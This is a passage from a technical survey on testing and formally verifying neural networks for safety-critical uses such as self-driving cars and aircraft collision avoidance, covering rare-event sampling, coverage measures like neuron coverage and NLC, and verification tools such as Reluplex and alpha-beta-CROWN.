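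The method can go badly wrong when the testers overlook a kind of failure. Suppose the network also fails whenever low sun hits its sensor, which happens for one input in 1,000, but the testers have concentrated so much on fog that low sun has only a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each test. There is a 99% chance that none of the 10,000 tests includes low sun, in which case the estimate is about one in 50 million when the true rate is one in 1,000. If one test does include it, that failure has a weight of 1,000 and the estimate jumps to 10%. Although the estimate is correct on average, it is wrong in nearly every run, and ordinary sampling would have done much better. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on language models, calls this "under-coverage" and warns that the estimate can collapse even though the tests contain more failures than before.

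Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose a two-part independent safety test for self-driving cars. The first part uses importance sampling. They build simulated traffic from recordings of real driving, make dangerous manoeuvres by other vehicles more frequent, and then weight the crashes to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic. The second part is a fixed set of scenarios, such as another car cutting in, at several levels of risk. They also cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, which is a reason not to test only under rare conditions.

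The accuracy of a crash rate estimated in simulation depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticises existing simulations of dangerous traffic for often leaving out the emergency response, the stage between a driver noticing the risk and the collision.

A simulator in which other drivers never brake or swerve at the last moment will produce too many crashes. The weights cannot correct this because they rely on the same model of how people drive. Liu and colleagues also test only a car's decisions when its sensors and software are working properly, so their test may not cover failures caused by poor obstacle detection in fog.

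Subset simulation is useful when testers don't know which conditions to make more frequent. It reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare near misses. To estimate a crash probability of about one in a million, testers could proceed as follows:

1. They run 1,000 random simulations, record the smallest gap between the car and any obstacle in each, and keep the 100 runs with the smallest gaps. The largest gap among these becomes the threshold.
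2. They make small random changes to the conditions of those 100 runs until they have 1,000 runs again. They accept changes according to how likely the new conditions are in use, and reject any that take the gap above the threshold.
3. They keep the closest 100 again, lower the threshold and repeat until about a tenth of the runs end in a crash.

Each stage is about a tenth as likely as the one before. If a tenth of the runs crash in the sixth stage, the estimated crash probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million, after about 6,000 simulations. Ordinary sampling would need an average of a million simulations to produce one crash.

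This method works only if near misses lead towards the failure. In fog, the braking network brakes normally for an obstacle at 13 m and not at all for one at 11 m, with no near misses in between. The method could use all its stages on some other condition with many near misses and never find the failure in fog.

### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail, rather than estimating its failure rate. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used it on the commercial planning software of a self-driving truck. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while a second program, the adversary, adds errors to that vehicle's perceived position. The adversary learns by trial and error. It scores higher for errors that are likely under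 an assumed sensor model, and it loses points if the run ends without a collision, especially if the vehicles stayed far apart.

They compared this with ordinary random sampling and with diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly keeps the 30% of error sequences that bring the vehicles closest together and trains a generative model to produce similar ones. Subset simulation builds on near misses in much the same way.

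| Method | Simulations in the final comparison | Share ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Both search methods had also used 1,000 simulations for training. The percentages measure how well each method finds collisions, not how often the truck would crash. Only the random sample gives a limit on the crash rate, and that limit is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, for this manoeuvre and this model of sensor errors.

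A higher share of collisions also doesn't mean a better search. Warner and colleagues found that adaptive stress testing tends to find the same failure pattern repeatedly, while the diffusion method found more varied and more likely failures. Of the diffusion method's nine collisions, four were physically unavoidable by the time the truck would have had to brake, and the team attributed the other five to the planner. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) makes the broader point that common search methods usually cover only a limited part of the failure space. Undiscovered failures may therefore remain after a search stops finding new ones.

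Warner and colleagues assumed the sensor's errors instead of measuring them on a real sensor. They used bell-curve errors that grow with distance, and treated these as the worst that the sensor's specification allows. They argue that a truck with a better sensor should be at least as safe. That is plausible for the size of the errors but not for their pattern over time. The model treats the error at each moment as independent of the one before, so a long run of errors in the same direction is extremely unlikely. A misaligned sensor would normally produce such a run. A sensor that fails to detect the other vehicle for two seconds produces no position during that time, and none of the three methods could have tested this case.

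## Experiments on coverage measured inside the network and in learned features

Testers of networks that take images or text often have neither a list of conditions for dividing the domain into cells nor a distribution for estimating a failure rate. Many researchers have therefore looked for coverage measures that don't need a written description of the domain. Some count the neurons that a test suite activates. Others train a second network to find the main ways in which inputs vary, then count the combinations of these that the suite includes. Several experiments have examined whether suites with higher coverage on these measures find more failures.

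### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 with DeepXplore, a tool that generates test inputs for neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test. Tian and colleagues used the same measure in DeepTest, which makes new tests for self-driving networks by transforming existing images.

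Researchers hoped that each pattern of active neurons would work like a homogeneous cell of the input domain. A test suite that reached every pattern would then cover the domain without anyone having to describe the domain first.

Neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, so it doesn't measure how many combinations of active and inactive neurons the tests produce. A hundred neurons can form 2^100 such combinations, but a few tests may activate every neuron at least once. Suppose one neuron in the braking network is active when the obstacle is nearer than 20 m, and another when visibility is under 50 m. A test at 11 m in clear weather activates the first, and a test at 80 m in dense fog activates the second. These tests give 100% coverage of the two neurons, but neither test lies in the failure region, where both neurons are active at once.

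Even tests that cover every activation pattern can miss unacceptable outputs. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero if its weighted sum is negative and otherwise outputs the sum itself. The network treats inputs that activate the same neurons alike in that it applies the same linear formula to them, but the result can be acceptable for some of those inputs and unacceptable for others. If the braking network's safety margin in fog is the distance minus 12 for obstacles between 10 and 14 m away, the network passes a test at 13 m and fails at 11 m, even though the same neurons are active in both tests.

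Later measures, including several that Ma and colleagues proposed in 2018 under the name DeepGauge, divide the neurons' behaviour more finely. For k-multisection coverage, the tester records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, divides that range into k equal sections and calculates the share of sections that the tests reach. If a neuron's range is 0 to 10 and k is 10, outputs of 2.3, 2.7 and 8.1 cover two sections out of ten. Boundary coverage counts how many neurons have outputs below their training range and how many have outputs above it.

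Sun and colleagues (2018) adapted a criterion from aircraft software, where testers of the most critical programs must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Their version, sign-sign coverage, requires two tests for each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers. Between the two tests, only the first neuron may change in its layer, and the second neuron's output must change sign. Such tests must be hard to find when a layer has thousands of neurons. The measure also takes a lot of computation, since 5,000 tests form about 12.5 million pairs to compare.

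Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, left sign-sign coverage out of their experiments because of this cost, but they tried most of the simpler measures on language models. These suites of 5,000 texts gave the following average coverage on classification tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing:

| Measure | Llama-2 | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 96.6% | 100% | 99.1% |
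| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 60.3% | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 37.1% | 83.0% | 70.1% |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 10 | 98.9% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 87.5% | 93.0% | 87.3% |
| Boundary coverage | 45.0% | 49.6% | 49.7% |

The threshold affects coverage in the same way as the size of the boxes in an operational design domain. For Llama-2, the same tests cover nearly all of the neurons or little more than a third, depending on the threshold the tester picks.

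The suites also contained only texts that the models had classified correctly, so BERT's suite reached full neuron coverage without including any failures. The researchers then altered a few letters or words in each text and produced an equally large set that the model got wrong.

### Errors compared with harmless changes

Earlier studies had cast doubt on neuron coverage. Dong and colleagues stated their result in the title of a 2019 paper, *There is limited correlation between coverage and robustness for deep neural networks*. Robustness here means how well a network withstands small changes to its inputs. According to *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that raising neuron coverage can produce less natural inputs and may correlate negatively with finding faults.

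A negative correlation could arise because a tool that tries to activate new neurons can often do so with odd inputs, which may lie outside the specified domain. Boundary coverage is especially likely to lead to such inputs, because a neuron is most likely to leave its training range on an input unlike the training data. Testing inputs outside the domain leaves less time to test those inside it.

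Adding new inputs can also raise coverage whether or not they cause errors. Many papers had shown that coverage rises when testers add adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network fail, but the rise could have come from the inputs being new. To separate the two effects, Ren and colleagues made two slightly altered copies of each text, one that left the model's answer the same and one that made it wrong. In one pair of questions, changing "How" to "Htow" did not change the answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" led the model to call two different questions equivalent.

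They then compared how much each set of copies added to the coverage of the original texts, for 33 combinations of measure and model type. In their table, the harmless typos raised coverage by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the errors by 4.8. The abstract gives the difference as 0.32% and the results section as 0.28%, but calculating it from the table gives 0.23 points. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, since harmless typos account for about 95% of the rise by the table's figures and slightly more by the totals in the text.

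The small difference is probably real in many cases. Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on five subsamples, and errors added significantly more coverage than harmless changes in 16 of the 33 combinations. A tester still can't make much use of it. Boundary coverage rose by about 20 points for either kind of copy, so a tester who saw a rise of that size would learn almost nothing about whether the new tests had found failures.

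Part of the weakness may come from averaging. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and each neuron has an output for every token. Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's outputs over the whole text before comparing the result with the threshold. A question pair in their data has about 22 words on average, so a neuron that reacts strongly to one misspelt word could still have an unremarkable average. The model does mix information between words, which spreads the effect of a change, but using the highest output instead of the average might still separate errors from harmless typos better.

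### Using coverage to look for failures

Coverage might still help a tester decide what to try next. Ren and colleagues started with 1,000 texts and altered them at random, for example by replacing words with synonyms or changing the tense. Whenever an altered text raised coverage without causing an error, they queued it for further changes. They stopped after 10,000 altered texts and counted those that made the model fail.

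| Guidance | Failures in 10,000 altered texts |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Upper boundary only | 1,801 |
| All three measures together | 2,045 |

The abstract reports a gain of 4.56%, and the introduction reports 3.35%. The table supports the first figure, which is the difference in percentage points between 20.45% and 15.89%. That is 29% more failures than with random changes. The 3.35% figure does not appear in any of the paper's tables.

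Neuron coverage alone added 15 failures, which could easily be due to chance. The gain from all three measures is harder to attribute to chance, but calculating coverage takes time. The guided search took about 265 seconds, and the paper doesn't report a time for the random search. Random changes would find 2,045 failures in about 12,900 attempts if they kept succeeding at the same rate. Random search is therefore the better choice if making and checking another 2,900 texts takes less time than calculating coverage for 10,000.

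Some of the failures may also be mistakes by the test oracle. One of the tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and changing a verb's tense can change the right answer. The researchers excluded word swaps because they can change a sentence's meaning, as when "I saw a man with a telescope" becomes "I saw a telescope with a man". Having people check a sample of the failures would show how often the remaining changes also alter the right answer.

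Ren and colleagues found similar results for models with 110 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They did not test larger models, which would require substantially more computation.

### A coverage score that falls when tests are added

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues tried to remove the arbitrary thresholds altogether with Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures how much neurons' outputs vary over the test suite and how much they vary together. For each layer, the tester calculates the covariance of every pair of neurons, which is large when both outputs vary a lot and in step. The pairs include each neuron with itself, which gives that neuron's variance. The layer's score is the average absolute value of these covariances, and the total score is the sum over the layers.

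Kim and colleagues argued in 2026 that NLC isn't really a coverage measure. In their simplest example, two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 from a single neuron, giving a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even though the larger suite includes both original tests. Ren and colleagues saw the same effect in practice. NLC fell in all 13 of their whole-suite comparisons when they added texts that made the model fail.

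Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem and suggested ignoring any test that would lower the score. This makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs 10 and −10 come first, the score reaches 100 and the other two are ignored. If the tests with outputs 5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when the other two are added.

Kim and colleagues measured this effect on three image classifiers by shuffling the test images 20 times and recalculating the score each time. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest. On the larger ImageNet collection, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%, so two teams using the same network and test images could report scores that differ by about 10% if their images were in a different order.

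NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell from a score of 3 how much is missing or when to stop. With branch coverage, a score of 80% means that a fifth of the branches remain to be tested. NLC has no maximum because it doesn't use thresholds, which would divide the neurons' continuous range of outputs into separate targets to count. Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure without these faults may be possible, for instance one based on the volume that the outputs fill, though it could be hard to compute.

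They found that the single number loses other information too. The last layer contributed more than 89% of the total for every network they tried, so the score barely reflects the other layers. They recommend reporting each layer separately, much as programmers get a coverage figure for each file. Averaging the covariances also hides which neurons vary together. For example, suppose three neurons each have a variance of 4. If the first varies with the second and the second with the third, both with a covariance of 1, the layer gets the same score as it would if only the first and third varied together, with a covariance of 2.

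The reviewers propose replacing the average with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which corresponds to the volume over which the outputs spread. This would distinguish the two layers in the example, but they acknowledge that adding tests could still lower the score. The determinant would also be zero for any layer with at least as many neurons as there are tests, so it would be unusable for large layers unless the test suite is very large.

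### Measuring the diversity of a test suite

Researchers often judge a coverage measure by whether it gives higher scores to more diverse test suites. Yuan and colleagues compared 10,000 real images with suites made by adding random noise to copies of 100 of them. They assumed that a good measure must score the real images highest, followed by 100,000 noisy copies and then 10,000.

Ren and colleagues ran a similar experiment with text. The neuron measures produced the expected order in 44 of 55 cases, which was much better than they had done at detecting errors. For BERT, neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 was 83.0% for the original texts, 74.6% for the larger set of altered copies and 65.7% for the smaller one.

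Coverage also depended on the balance of categories. With 2,500 texts from one category, BERT's coverage was 59.0%. Adding another 2,500 from the same category raised it to 67.5%, while adding 2,500 from a different category raised it to 83.0%. The expected order appeared in 30 of 33 cases. A team that can label only some of its data could use such a measure to avoid choosing nearly identical inputs.

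Kim and colleagues dispute the assumption behind the first experiment, because diversity depends on what the tester compares. One method measures the difference between images pixel by pixel. Another compresses the tests together, since similar files then take up less space. A third compares the outputs of the network's neurons. Two images can look the same to a person but produce very different neuron outputs, as happens with many adversarial examples.

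They tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 by comparing how often the neurons produced each level of output for the full test set and for noisy copies of 100 images. When they chose the 100 images at random, the two distributions were almost identical. When they chose them from a single cluster of similar images, the distributions differed about 190 times as much. Forty well-chosen images were as diverse as all 10,000 by another published method, which groups images into clusters and counts the clusters that a test suite reaches.

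These results show that the assumed order doesn't always hold, but they don't show that 40 images are an adequate test suite. Matching the overall spread of neuron outputs is a weak requirement, and a measure that reaches its maximum after 40 images can't help a tester choose more. The kind of diversity a test suite needs depends on the failure it is meant to expose. Noisy copies of 100 clear-weather scenes may expose failures caused by sensor noise, but they won't expose failures caused by fog.

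Diversity and coverage also differ from the ability to find faults. A suite of only unusual cases may find many faults while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested. Kim and colleagues created 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier by imitating common developer mistakes. The ordinary test images detected 44 of them. Images with small adversarial changes that didn't alter the original network's classification detected 46. Yuan and colleagues had treated such images as a weak suite. The altered images are clearly of some use in finding faults, though a difference of two is too small to show that they are better than the ordinary ones.

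Kim and colleagues want researchers to compare coverage measures on faults of this kind, or ideally on real ones, instead of relying almost entirely on adversarial examples. This seems right for safety requirements in particular, because most of the inputs a car or aircraft will get wrong come from ordinary operation rather than from an attacker.

### Covering features learned from data

In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) apply t-way coverage to inputs from an image domain whose parameters nobody has written down. They get the parameters from a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together on the same images as the network under test. The encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the image from that list. Because the list is short, the numbers have to capture the main ways in which the images differ.

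On a collection of simple white shapes on a black background, one number turned out to represent the shape's horizontal position, and others its vertical position, size, rotation and type. Each image has 4,096 pixels, but five numbers describe almost everything that varies. The method then works as follows:

1. A filter rejects test images that look too different from the training data.
2. The encoder turns each remaining image into its list of numbers. The tester ignores any number that stays almost constant from image to image, because it carries no information.
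3. The tester also removes images whose lists are extremely unusual as a whole. A typical setting keeps the region that should contain 99.99% of inputs.
4. The tester divides each number's range into intervals that should each contain an equal share of inputs.
5. A program counts the combinations of intervals that the tests cover and divides by the number of combinations that are possible.

In Dola and colleagues' example, the suite has four images, one of which the filter rejects because it is completely black. Each of the five features has four intervals, so there are 20 single intervals to cover, and the other three images cover 11 of them, or 55%. The researchers then chose two lists of feature values that together covered the nine missing intervals. The decoder turned these lists into two new test images, which brought coverage to 100%.

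Covering every full combination would be impossible for realistic images. One of their autoencoders for CIFAR-10 used 63 features, which they divided into 20 intervals each. This gives 20^63 full combinations, a number with 82 digits. There are about 318 million combinations of intervals from three features, and each image covers 39,711 of them.

Because the researchers knew the true features of the simple shapes, they could check whether the measure responds to the variety of tests or only to their number. They started with images of shapes in the two smallest sizes, which covered 60.6% of the three-way combinations. Adding about 12,300 images in a third size raised coverage to 70.9%. Adding about 221,000 images in the original two sizes raised it only to 63.2%. Across the experiment, the smaller but more varied addition raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons.

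The autoencoder did not perform best for rotation. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so images with new rotation values often showed nothing new. Learning only from the images was an advantage here, because a tester working from the written list of rotations would have counted identical images as different cases.

The evidence that test suites with higher coverage find more faults is weaker than the published figures suggest. Dola and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of misclassified images. But they built each sequence of 20 suites by adding images to the previous suite, so neither value could fall. A rank correlation compares only the order of the values, so any quantity that rises from suite to suite, such as the number of images, would also give a result close to 1. A fairer experiment would compare suites of equal size that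 differ in coverage.

### Features and inputs missing from the data

The coverage figure depends on the autoencoder. Four autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10 found 11, 11, 25 and 63 useful features in the same images and gave different coverage for the same tests. The autoencoders with the most features generally fitted the method's assumptions best and gave the highest coverage. Two teams can therefore compare their figures only if they use the same trained autoencoder, intervals and filter.

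It is also uncertain which generated images are valid. Dola and colleagues produced 2,000 images with DeepTest and DeepXplore and passed them to three filters. One accepted 1,628, another 1,686 and the third 1,845, so the choice of filter can change the number of valid tests by more than 200. The most thorough filter was slow, taking about three hours for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Replacing it with the strictest one reduced the running time of the whole method from 11,047 seconds to 893.

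The researchers tuned the filter for CIFAR-10 using images that were obviously out of place, such as handwritten digits, clothing, faces and random noise. Telling a photograph of a lorry from a handwritten 7 is much easier than deciding whether a blurred picture of a lorry belongs in the domain of a driving system. A filter could do the first almost perfectly and still be unreliable at the second, which matters for safety.

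A more basic problem is that the autoencoder and the filter both learn from the training data. If those data contain no fog, the autoencoder is unlikely to learn a feature for it. The filter may then reject foggy test images as too unusual, and the suite can reach 100% coverage without them. Sahu and Carlan's network missed far more stop signs in artificial snow, but an autoencoder trained on the same snow-free images would be poor at revealing that snow was missing. Someone who knows that the vehicle will operate in winter can add snow to the list.

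Even when the data contain a rare condition, tests can cover every equal-probability interval without including it. Suppose the autoencoder learns a feature for visibility from the desert fleet's images, and the tester divides its range into 20 intervals that each contain 5% of the inputs. The interval for the worst visibility would include everything from slight haze to the dense fog that occurs once in a million inputs, and one image of slight haze would cover that interval. The step that keeps 99.99% of inputs might also discard the dense fog. Testers who care about rare conditions would need narrower intervals at the ends of each range, chosen by importance rather than frequency.

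The learned features also have no names. If a combination of intervals is missing, the tester can generate an image for it with the decoder but may not know what condition the image represents. The image has no label either. A person can label an image of clothing at a glance, but labeling an image for a braking network requires the distance to an obstacle, which nobody can measure in a generated scene.

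A team can avoid some of these problems by comparing the learned features with its written ODD. It could take images from each listed condition, such as fog or a wet road, and check whether the filter accepts them and whether the encoder separates them from ordinary images. If either check fails, the learned coverage figure contains no useful information about that condition, and the team needs to count tests for it separately.

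## Formal verification: checking every input in a region

Activation patterns are much more useful for proof than for testing, where they make poor cells. Within each pattern the network computes a simple formula, so a formal verification tool can check a requirement for every input in a region. The tool returns a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

### How a solver deals with infinitely many inputs

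Most of these tools work on networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), the neurons described earlier that output zero instead of a negative sum. A ReLU is active when it passes on its sum and inactive when it outputs zero.

When the pattern of active and inactive neurons is fixed, every layer only multiplies and adds, so the whole network is one linear formula. The conditions that keep each neuron active or inactive are also linear, so the inputs that share a pattern fill a region with flat sides. Over such a region, a linear formula takes its lowest value at a corner. Linear programming, a standard technique, finds that value without checking every point in the region.

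In fog, the braking network's margin is the distance in metres minus 12, for distances between 10 and 14 m. A linear program finds the lowest margin in this range, −2 at 10 m, which is a failure. If the lowest margin had been positive, every distance in the range would have been safe.

A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 activation patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. That is too many to check one at a time, so a practical tool has to handle many at once.

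### A proof for two neurons

Suppose a braking network uses only the distance d and has two neurons:

> a = ReLU(d − 10)
>
> b = ReLU(10 − d)
>
> margin = 15 − a − b

The margin must never be negative for distances from 0 to 20 m. This requirement holds because one neuron always outputs zero and the other outputs at most 10, so the margin is at least 5.

The simplest way to attempt a proof is to calculate the lowest and highest value of each neuron separately. Both a and b lie between 0 and 10, so the margin lies between 15 − 10 − 10 = −5 and 15. The lower bound is negative, so these interval bounds prove nothing. They allow a and b to be 10 at the same time, which would require the obstacle to be at both 20 m and 0 m.

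One split solves the problem:

- If the first neuron is active, d is between 10 and 20 m. Then a is between 0 and 10, b is 0, and the margin is at least 5.
- If the first neuron is inactive, d is between 0 and 10 m. Then a is 0, b is between 0 and 10, and the margin is again at least 5.

The two cases include every distance, so the requirement holds.

Bounding each output with a straight line gives the same result without a split. The output a never rises above the line d/2, which joins its values at 0 and 20 m. Likewise, b never rises above 10 − d/2. When the tool adds the two lines, d cancels out, so a + b is at most 10 and the margin is at least 5. Bound propagation carries lines like these through the network layer by layer, which preserves some of the dependence between neurons. But the lines are only approximate. At 10 m, for example, the upper bound on a is 5, while a itself is 0.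 In a deep network such errors accumulate, and the lower bound on the margin can be negative even though the requirement is true.

### Splitting as little as possible

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver that postpones splitting. It extends the simplex algorithm, a method for solving linear programs. The solver stores each neuron's weighted sum and output as separate numbers and allows them to be temporarily inconsistent while it searches for a counterexample.

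One example is a two-neuron network that outputs the absolute value of its input. The solver checks whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output of at least 0.5. It sets the output to 0.5, which forces one neuron's output to 0.5 while that neuron's weighted sum is still 0. It corrects the sum to 0.5, then adjusts the network's input, and finally the other neuron's sum. All the values are then consistent, so the solver has found such an input without splitting.

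In experiments by Katz and colleagues, the solver split on a neuron only after correcting it five times. Each split also narrows the possible values of other neurons. After splitting on about 10% of the neurons, the solver could often determine whether each of the others was active.

Newer tools mostly use branch and bound. The best known is α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 and 2026 editions of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe it, the tool combines bound propagation with splitting. In outline, branch and bound works as follows:

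1. The tool calculates a lower bound on the margin over the whole region.
2. If the bound is zero or more, the region is safe. If the tool finds an input with a negative margin, it reports a counterexample and stops.
3. Otherwise it splits the region in two, either by dividing the range of an input or by treating a neuron as active in one part and inactive in the other.
4. It repeats these steps for each part until every part is safe or time runs out.

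The α in the name refers to adjusting the lines that bound each undecided ReLU from below. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and the tool searches for the slopes that give the best final result. The β refers to using the decisions made at each split when computing the bounds. Both calculations run on graphics processors, so the tool can work on many parts of the region at once.

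### What NP-completeness means in practice

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a requirement of this kind is NP-complete. Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each of several variables so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause might be "p or q or r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check the clause:

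> 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + r))

This equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. If the network adds up the results for n clauses, its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. An extra part of the network handles inputs between 0 and 1. A tool that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

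The result implies that any tool will probably take far too long on some networks, but not that a particular trained network is hard to verify. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them with an average time limit of about 100 seconds, though larger puzzles could still be too hard for these tools.

NP-completeness also affects how easily a verifier's answer can be checked. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. No similarly quick check is known for every claim that there is no counterexample, so the user has to trust the tool or ask for a proof, possibly a very long one, that another program can check.

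### The ACAS Xu proofs

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers planned to store its decisions in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five possible instructions ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the lowest score is the best.

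Katz and colleagues checked ten requirements, each over whole ranges of inputs. They applied some requirements to many networks and others to only one.

| Requirement | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
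| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two requirements) | Proved for 42 networks each | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False | 11 hours |
| Three other checks for consistent advice | Proved | 83 hours |

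The cases that produced an answer took about ten days of computing in total. In proving the first requirement, Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network, far fewer than the 2^300 possible activation patterns.

The counterexample after "weak left" exposed a real discrepancy between the network and the original table. Simulations had also shown it, and the team planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures of the second requirement came from the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The team decided that this behavior was acceptable. It may well be, but the requirement then needed correcting. Reviewers should ask for the reasons whenever a developer relaxes a requirement after seeing it fail.

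Verification has since become much faster. VNN-COMP 2026 used the same ten requirements in 186 combinations with the 45 networks. Three tools settled all 186, including the five that Reluplex could not finish, with a time limit of under two minutes for each. They produced 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN completed many of the proofs in about two seconds, although on newer hardware than Katz and colleagues had.

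These proofs apply to every combination of the five inputs in the stated ranges. Getting the same assurance from Lipschitz bounds could easily require millions of tests.

### Proving that the aircraft do not collide

A network can give sensible advice at every moment and still let two aircraft collide, for instance if its advice keeps changing. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe requirements like those for ACAS Xu as sanity checks. They instead ask whether any encounter can end with the aircraft too close together, defined as less than 100 ft apart vertically and 500 ft horizontally.

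One of the systems they analysed was VerticalCAS, whose cells the German Aerospace Center later counted. Their version used nine small networks, one for each previous instruction. The analysis follows a whole set of situations through time:

1. A verification tool determines which instructions the network could give anywhere in the set.
2. The analysis applies every acceleration that the pilot might use in response. A pilot in level flight who receives an instruction to climb accelerates at between 8.33 and 16.2 ft/s². After one second, the aircraft has gained between about 4 and 8 ft and is climbing at between 500 and 970 ft/min.
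3. All the resulting situations form the next set, and the process repeats until the aircraft are no longer apart horizontally.
4. If none of the final situations has a vertical gap under 100 ft, no collision is possible under these assumptions.

The sets are deliberately too large, so they include situations that could never occur. If they contain no collision, the system is safe, but a collision in them may be a false alarm.

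Julian and Kochenderfer obtained proofs for VerticalCAS and for HorizontalCAS, a similar system that advises turns. They then widened the assumed ranges of acceleration and turn rate until the proof failed, which shows how far pilots can depart from the assumed behaviour. They could also include pilot delay, which a count of cells over VerticalCAS's five variables leaves out.

This analysis follows each encounter to its end, which is the only way to tell whether a network's disagreement with the original table is harmless or could cause a collision. Comparing single outputs shows only how often the two agree, which was 94.9% of the time for the VerticalCAS networks. The analysis also covers a mistaken instruction to climb towards an intruder, a case that the German Aerospace Center's rule about diverging aircraft removes from the test plan.

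The main limitation is that the analysis assumes particular behaviour. For VerticalCAS, it assumes that the intruder flies level and that the pilot follows the instructions within the stated limits. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) cites several other analyses of this kind for collision-avoidance networks.

### What the tools could settle in 2025 and 2026

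The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 25 benchmarks, each a set of related cases, and seven tools in the final evaluation. In 2026 there were 30 benchmarks and 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 cases, of which α,β-CROWN settled 3,164, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied widely between benchmarks:

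| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | False | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Larger photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
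| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN's overall figure of 94% is inflated because it includes 1,080 cases from two tiny text classifiers, all of which it settled. Without them, it settled 91%. But the organisers of the photograph benchmarks had left out images that a basic method could already handle, so the tools would do better on an ordinary selection.

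A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every case for VGG-16 but left more than a third unsolved for vision transformers, which have less than a thousandth as many parameters. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The size of the region also matters, and some of the VGG-16 cases allow only a single pixel to change.

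Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 cases. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. The organisers marked none of its answers as wrong, but they marked at least one wrong answer from another tool.

### Wrong proofs and rounding errors

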